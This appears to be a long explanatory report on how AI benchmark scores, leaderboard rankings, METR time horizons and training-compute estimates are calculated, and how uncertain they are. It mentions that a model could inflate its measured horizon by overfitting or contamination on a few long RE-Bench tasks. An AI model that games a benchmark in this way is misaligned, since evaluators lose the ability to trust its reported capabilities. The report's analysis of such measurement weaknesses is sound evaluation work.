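### Right once or right every time

The number of tries can change what a score means as well as its size. A tester can report how often a model is right on one try (pass@1), on at least one of k tries (pass@k), or on all k tries (pass^k). If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

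*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Google, measures the difference between answering correctly once and answering correctly consistently. The researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the leader.

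Both numbers are correct, but they suit different uses. Someone who checks every answer can accept 97%. A company that wants to run a model unsupervised on a repetitive job needs to know how often it will finish the whole job without a mistake, and a pass@1 score overstates that rate. The difference was far larger for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

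The exam included an original question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. This excluded the questions that every model always got right, so the 86% doesn't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general. The scores are probably lower than they would be on a random selection of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a business that uses a model only for text can expect fewer of these errors.

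### Publishing the best of many versions

Selection raises scores even when the questions are secret and every model works under the same conditions. The best-known dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

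Each score is partly skill and partly luck. If a developer privately tests several versions and publishes only the highest score, it tends to pick a version that was lucky. If it tests 27 equally good versions, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

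LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the higher of two scores exploits that noise. The intervals were about 20 points in each direction, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high.

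The operators had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation puts the benefit of ten versions at about 100 points, but their main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since more versions should give a larger benefit. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how widely the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win a little under 52% of votes against an equal rival.

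LMArena also argued that new votes after release remove the bias, and that helping developers find their best version is a good thing. Both points are reasonable, since fresh votes do correct a lucky start and a version that wins because it is better deserves its place. But people often quote the score from launch day, when the bias is largest. LMArena seems to have partly accepted this, since it planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

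The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Both sides had something at stake, since LMArena was defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first response had skipped the main issue, that hiding the losing scores rewards companies for gaming the leaderboard.

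Fixed benchmarks have the same weakness, and there are no new votes to correct it. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so choosing the best one raises the score less than it would if their results were independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the other three leads would also be too small if the developer had secretly tested three versions.

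Selection tends to make the top score on a long leaderboard too high, even when nobody hides any results, because the top place usually goes to a model that is both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models again on each set and measuring how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, two tied for first at 79.2%, which the method reduced to 78.3%. The method could not clearly separate the top 13 entries from one another.

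An excess of 0.9 points is small compared with the possible effects of contamination or a better scaffold, but it is larger than many of the gains that developers present as progress. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

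## How a time horizon is calculated and how uncertain it is

A time horizon, like a benchmark score, is calculated from a list of tasks that a model passed or failed. METR also uses the time each task takes a skilled person, and fits a curve that converts the passes and failures into hours. The result has the uncertainty of a score on a test with a few hundred questions, plus any error in the human times and the choice of curve.

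### Timing people on 228 tasks

Between January and November 2026, METR's estimates came from a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1. By METR's count, 157 of them belong to HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are very short software tasks, and the other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take a person roughly a working day. The shortest tasks in TH1.1 take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

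METR pays professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean suits working times because people differ by multiples, and it lets someone who takes twice as long as usual cancel out someone who takes half as long.

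Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks usually have about four human attempts each. They also report that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks (about 66), in some cases because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for those tasks.

Timed attempts and expert estimates are both rough measures of a task's length. METR calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at eight hours could take two hours or 32.

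### Fitting a curve to each model

METR runs each model on each task six to eight times and marks every run as a pass or a fail. It then assumes that the model's chance of success falls with the length of the task along an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β (beta) describe the model. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

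The tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. With a horizon of 12 hours, the formula then gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
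| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. A success rate of 80% requires (t / h)^β to equal 1/4, so:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This model's 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives "12 hours" or "1.2 hours" depending on whether the model has to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. METR publishes horizons at both rates but none at 99%. The formula would give about 20 seconds at 99%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR explains that an accurate 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it badly.

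Such a gentle slope also makes the 50% horizon hard to estimate precisely. If the true chance of success on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, the horizon would be nearly 17 hours, and if it were 45%, the horizon would be under nine. An error of five points is unremarkable for a benchmark score, but here it raises the headline number by 40% or lowers it by 28%.

### How METR gets the interval

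METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different tasks. The computer draws task families at random from the original 80 or so, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It fits a new curve to the resulting sample to get a time horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

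Starting with families correctly widens the interval, for the same reason that related questions widen the margin of error on a benchmark score. Repeated attempts at one task are even more alike than tasks in the same family. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would pass all its runs or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%. Running each task 20 times instead of six would therefore add little information, and METR needs more tasks to narrow the interval much.

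### Recalculating Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its method, METR published a detailed check of how much other reasonable choices of method would change its results. The check focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to those choices. The fixed-slope figure below is derived from METR's noise-adjusted result for that method.

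| Calculation | 50% time horizon | Compared with the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | about 14h 30m | +21% |
| Corrected on 3 March | 11h 59m | |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8h 20m | −30% |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7h 38m | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | −40% |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5h 20m | −55% |

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty added to a calculation to discourage extreme values. METR's penalty grew with the square of the slope, so it made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the set are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. METR had no good reason to use this kind of penalty, so the 14.5-hour figure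 is out of date. The other figures in the table depend on choices that statisticians could disagree about.

The standard curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a failure on one weighs heavily in the fit. A failure with a predicted chance of one in 1,000 counts ten times as much as a failure at even odds. Language models occasionally fail easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. To measure the effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed data showed strictly better performance. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

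METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the methods, it repeatedly hid one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar comparison and also preferred the shared slope, on 11 of 12 measures. Twelve hours was therefore probably somewhat high, even as a summary of METR's own data.

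The private-task figure leaves out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Excluding them changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks like these, which involve making a program or system perform better.

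METR's explanation, that a few tasks can have a large effect, seems right. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had warned a few months earlier that a model could gain a much longer horizon by getting the long RE-Bench tasks right, through luck or overfitting. If the successes were real, 7h 11m is no better an estimate than 12 hours, because it excludes some of the few long tasks in the set. But the lower figure shows how much of the 12 hours came from those tasks.

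The case for the noise adjustment is stronger because it addresses a known bias. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too long by chance, so a model that passes one gets credit for a longer task than it completed. METR could not remove the noise from the data, so it added more, simulating 200 datasets at each of several noise levels, and found that the horizon of Opus 4.6 grew as noise increased. It then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

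The result was 7h 38m, and three other curves, adjusted the same way, gave 6h 49m to 7h 51m. The agreement is encouraging, but extending a trend beyond the data is risky. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contains, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

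Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected estimate. All six figures in the table lie within it, though 5h 20m is almost exactly at its lower end. Two of METR's other calculations with private tasks and a noise adjustment give 5h 9m and 5h 13m, just below the interval.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give estimates within the published interval. This is true but not very reassuring, because the interval already allows for chance in which tasks are in the set and so should cover something like the private-task figure. It doesn't allow for noise in the human times, and a corrected estimate would need its own interval. If the interval around the corrected estimate of 5h 20m were proportionally as wide as the published one, it would run from about 2.4 to 29 hours.

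### Counting the people who failed

Every recalculation since February has lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6, but METR left out one correction that would raise it, so the true figure isn't necessarily well below 12 hours. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in six and eight hours, and two give up after ten. METR records the task's length as 6.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. The people who gave up would have needed more than ten hours, so the typical time is longer than 6.9 hours.

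ErnestScribbler's reanalysis accounted for the failed attempts, which raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Applying that increase to the noise-adjusted 7h 38m would give roughly 10 or 11 hours, close to METR's corrected figure. This calculation is crude, because both corrections concern the same human times and may not simply multiply, but it shows that the direction of the overall error is unclear. A fair summary of the evidence would be "around 10 hours, and possibly half or several times that".

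### Running out of long tasks

The published interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, running from a bit less than half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Intervals stretch like this as a model approaches saturation, the point at which it solves nearly all of a test.

The set has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than two hours, which constrain the curve for a model with a two-hour horizon, but it has few tasks longer than 12 hours. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts 37% success even on 30-hour tasks, and TH1.1 has nothing longer. Some of the bootstrap's random draws contain mostly long tasks that the model passed. The curve then declines only slightly over the range of task lengths in the data and reaches 50% far beyond it. The failures on shorter tasks limit how low the estimate can go, but almost nothing limits how high it can go.

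When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also recalculated the estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. This supports the bootstrap intervals, but the test is weak because METR built the larger task set on the old one. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new set was also nearly saturated.

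In May, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR does not trust TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours, so "at least 16 hours" reflects a limit of the test. The model's true horizon could be shorter, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours.

That interval is about as narrow as so few long tasks allow. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 8.5 hours would pass 51% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 55 hours would pass 76%. The horizons differ more than sixfold, but the success rates differ by only 25 points. With 31 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate in that range is about 17 points in each direction, so even a perfect choice of curve could not have separated the two cases with much confidence.

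Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6, but their intervals overlap almost completely, and the upper end of the Mythos Preview interval is lower. The models may still differ in ability. Hours were no longer a good way to express that difference, but a paired comparison of their results could still reveal it.

### What the November tasks changed

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update based on a new set of tasks, TH2. The set includes much longer tasks, so some should again be beyond the horizons of the best models. Kinniment and colleagues did not present the new set as a solution, and the title of their update ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

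Newsroom America describes the human times as "estimated". Timing several professionals on a task that lasts weeks would be slow and expensive, so METR probably has to rely more on estimates, the less accurate of its two sources. Longer tasks should reduce the uncertainty from running out of data, but they may increase the uncertainty about how long each task takes a human.

The update, which is specifically about abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, also covers more open-ended work. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are hard to put on a curve that needs a clear pass or fail, but they matter for interpreting a horizon, because a model could have a very long horizon on tasks that a program can check and still do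 poorly on tasks that need judgement.

Comparing an old model with a new one is reliable only if METR has calculated both time horizons on the same tasks, as was also the case after the January update.

### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase in the horizon takes up the same space. A reader will naturally assume that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using TH1.1 and results from 26 models.

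They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. Applied to METR's data, it estimates each task's difficulty from which models passed it. They could then plot difficulty against human time and fit a line of any shape, as long as it never fell. METR's standard curve assumes that the line is straight when time is on a logarithmic scale.

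Plotted against task length, difficulty for AI rises in a nearly straight line over most of the range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the line is almost flat, so the 30-minute tasks in TH1.1 are hardly more difficult for AI than the 2-minute ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small improvement, while the next tenfold increase requires a much larger one.

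The correction matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o. Some of these models' new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The new method predicted hidden results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so this reanalysis does little to settle the horizon of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

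Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model a unitless ability score. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's numbers therefore seem to measure general ability on these tasks well, but the conversion of that ability into minutes is less dependable, at least in the lower part of the chart.

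The upper part could have the same problem. Nobody knows whether the increase in difficulty for AI from a 30-hour task to a 100-hour task is as large as a straight line implies. The line could flatten again or steepen, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that checks based on a straight line would not detect the change. They suggest publishing a plot of difficulty against human time next to the horizons, which would be especially useful for TH2.

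### Whether the trend is safer than the numbers

METR replies to critics that the long-run slope of the chart matters more than the value for any one model. This is mathematically sound because the pace of growth depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same.

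The two outside reanalyses mostly support METR. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time barely changed even when individual horizons changed a lot. Nguyen and Fithian changed the estimates for several older models but did not dispute the exponential growth.

The recalculations of Opus 4.6 are a harder test because they affect recent models much more than old ones, so their effects don't cancel out. GPT-4 has a horizon of about four minutes, so a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings. At 5h 20m, the lowest figure in the table, the increase would still be 80-fold, or 6.3 doublings, which is far too large to be a product of the method. Growth over those three years would be about 16% slower, and a trend fitted to many models would change less than that.

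The reply is much weaker over a few months. According to Cotra, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, or 2.4 times as long. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. If restricting the tasks changed Opus 4.5's horizon as little as it changed most other models', Opus 4.6's was only about 1.4 times as long. Much of the apparent leap came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anyone who wants to know whether progress has recently sped up has to rely on the last few points on the chart, which have the widest intervals and are the most sensitive to method.

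The long-run slope may also understate how fast horizons are growing. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than its other contractors would. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and recent models' horizons would be too short compared with older models'. ErnestScribbler identified this as the only bias that could change the doubling time but can't be tested with the published data, and asked METR for the data needed.

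## How training compute is estimated when developers do not publish it

Only the developer can count the operations that went into training a model, although anyone with access to the model can run a benchmark on it. When the developer doesn't publish the total, outsiders have to estimate it from what they can learn about the model's size, the chips used, the money spent or the test results. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and 10^25 (a tenth of that).

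### Counting operations and counting chips

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes a token during training, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

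Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reported the same total, though it may well have used the same formula.

Counting the operations in each layer of a model is more exact than using the formula. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of notable AI models, does this count for the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most later language models follow. The count gives 7.0 × 10^18 operations. The formula gives about 9.6 × 10^18, or 37% more, because it includes some 60 million parameters that the model looks up but never multiplies. The formula works better for large models, where such parameters are a tiny share of the total.

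The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those parameters belong in the formula. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, entering the full number makes the estimate eight times too high.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Delays in memory and networks usually keep it to between 30% and 50% in large training runs. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

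2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21

With a utilisation of 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Because the result depends on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

### Working backwards for closed models

When the developer of a closed model publishes none of these inputs, press reports sometimes supply them. Epoch AI, for example, based its estimate for GPT-4 on second-hand reports, from which it roughly worked out the number of chips and the length of the run.

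Analysts can also convert spending into compute. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, runs at 40% utilisation, and costs $2 an hour. Each dollar then buys about 7 × 10^17 operations, and a run of 10^26 costs roughly $140 million. If the true price is $1 or $4 an hour, the same run costs $70 million or $280 million.

This works fairly well when the money was spent on a single training run, but company totals are much less useful. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could also afford a run ten times as large, and we couldn't tell from the total which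 size it had chosen.

When there is little other evidence, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models whose scores and training compute are both known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the point on the curve that matches a closed model's score and reads off the compute. It checks whether the estimate holds up when it leaves some results out, and combines the estimate with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

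The method assumes that the closed model's developer is about as good at turning compute into test scores as the developers of the reference models. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But developers keep many of their improvements secret. If one of them has learned to reach the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Contamination also pushes the estimate up, because it raises scores without adding compute.

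Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes, makes estimates of compute from benchmark scores even less reliable. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77% at its high setting. Epoch AI's best guess was that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. On a curve fitted to older models, that jump in score would correspond to a far larger increase in compute.

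Estimating pretraining compute from a capability score could put two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after pretraining, which usually means more pretraining compute. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Using estimates made this way to study how compute affects benchmark scores is also circular. Epoch AI tells researchers to filter them out, and records the method behind each estimate so that they can.

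### How the errors combine

Suppose an estimate multiplies the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation, and each could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because all three are unlikely to be too high at once. Errors in multiplied quantities combine through their logarithms, so the typical error of the product is:

2^√3 ≈ 3.3

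An estimate of 10^26 would then have a range from 3 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26. If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, the error would be a factor of 8.

It is often doubtful that the estimates of a model's size and its training data are independent. Developers tend to train larger models on more data, so someone estimating compute may guess the model's size and then derive the amount of data from it. If the guessed size is too high by a factor of two, so is the amount of data, and the compute estimate is too high by a factor of four.

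Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels. It has defined the labels as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*.

| Label | Range | Applied to an estimate of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

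Epoch AI can label an estimate "Confident" even if it has to assume the utilisation, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. If the chips and the training time are informed guesses, the label is typically "Speculative", as in the documentation's example, GPT-4. The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and amount of data), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

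Publishing these ranges is commendably honest. They show that, for many closed models, training compute could have been above or below 10^26 FLOP. A chart that plots each estimate as a dot doesn't show this uncertainty.

### What a total includes

Two people with perfect information could still publish different totals for one model, because they might not count the same things.

Reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to matter much. According to Epoch AI's article, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a later reasoning model, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 71%. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold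 a year. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to make up the larger part of training compute before long.

Epoch AI's descriptions of its compute totals differ on how they treat post-training. The article says that the total adds pretraining and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The database documentation says that compute for "finetuning" goes in a separate column, and that what counts as finetuning depends partly on the developer's wording. The difference was trivial when post-training was 5% of the total. If a model's reinforcement learning takes as much compute as its pretraining, including it doubles the total.

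Epoch AI's estimates leave out the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, this compute equaled about 25% of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI considers a relatively extreme case. The usual totals also omit the compute for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", can make a much bigger difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% as much training compute. If the total included the teacher's training, it would be about 34 times as large. Both totals are reasonable, since the smaller is the compute needed to make a student when the teacher already exists and the larger is the compute needed to start from nothing.

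The first formula leaves out failed runs and experiments because it counts only the data that the finished model was trained on. But if a developer builds directly on an older model, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train that model. The estimate for a model made by training an existing one a little longer therefore includes all of the earlier compute.

Compute estimates also depend on what counts as an operation. Some sources count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which Epoch AI converts to two. Numerical precision matters too, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit ones. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so totals for the same chips running for the same time can differ by about a factor of two.

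### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, published an essay on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It described a new generation of models, "Gen3", trained with more than 10^26 operations, or at least ten times as many as GPT-4. He put Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 in this group.

Anthropic then told Mollick that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. He changed the essay and added a note at the top identifying the mistake and who corrected it.

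The two things Anthropic told him are consistent. At the prices assumed earlier, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 he had used. To reach 10^26 on that budget, Anthropic would have had to pay about 43 cents per chip-hour. This is a rough check, since Anthropic may have used other chips and the cost may not cover every stage of training.

Mollick called the new label the only significant change to the essay, but the correction weakened his argument. He had credited the new generation's abilities partly to the size of its training runs. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his evidence for this was Grok 3 and a guess about OpenAI's o3. He also found Claude 3.7 Sonnet similar to Grok 3 on benchmarks and cleverer for his purposes. If a model with much less training compute could match Grok 3, scale explained less of the improvement than the essay suggested.

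The corrected essay still says that o3 "seems to be a Gen3 model", but later evidence makes this doubtful. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text before reinforcement learning. A Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3. These losses are so close that the two models probably had similar pretraining. Unless GPT-4o was already close to 10^26, o3 could have passed that level only through an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

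Mollick's definition was also weak because it used ten times GPT-4's compute as the standard, and the figure for GPT-4's compute is itself a speculative estimate. If that estimate were 10^25, Epoch AI's range for speculative estimates would extend up to 3 × 10^26.

### Kaplan's statement in December 2026

The next correction covered far more models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

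He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if nothing restricted its internal research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

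There are few specific public estimates to compare with this. One comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began the next day under a post by the pseudonymous user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, who has published several such estimates there, replied that he had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26.

Nesov had worked partly from prices. He estimated the cost of running Opus from what Anthropic charges for it and a plausible profit margin. He then used an assumed utilisation to convert that cost into a number of active parameters, and an assumed ratio of data to parameters to get the number of training tokens. After Kaplan's statement, he changed several of these assumptions. The token and compute figures below follow from his parameters and ratios.

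| | First guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The model shrank by less than a third, but the compute fell to about a quarter. Size counts twice in this calculation, since a smaller model also gets less data, and Nesov also halved the ratio of data to model size. He switched his assumption from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, so his estimate of the hardware only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

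Nesov already knew the answer should probably be below 10^26 and looked for reasonable inputs that would produce such a result, so the revised guess doesn't confirm Kaplan's statement. Other combinations of inputs would also have worked, and Kaplan's statement doesn't show which input was wrong.

The statement also leaves room for large exceptions. "Most" means a majority of all the Claude models released in 2026, including smaller ones such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Nesov thought the statement was consistent with more than 10^26 for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He expected Opus 4.5 to 4.8 to be below 10^26. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the statement doesn't cover it directly. Opus 4.6 would fit the description of a model that advanced the frontier, because it had the longest time horizon METR had measured when it came out.

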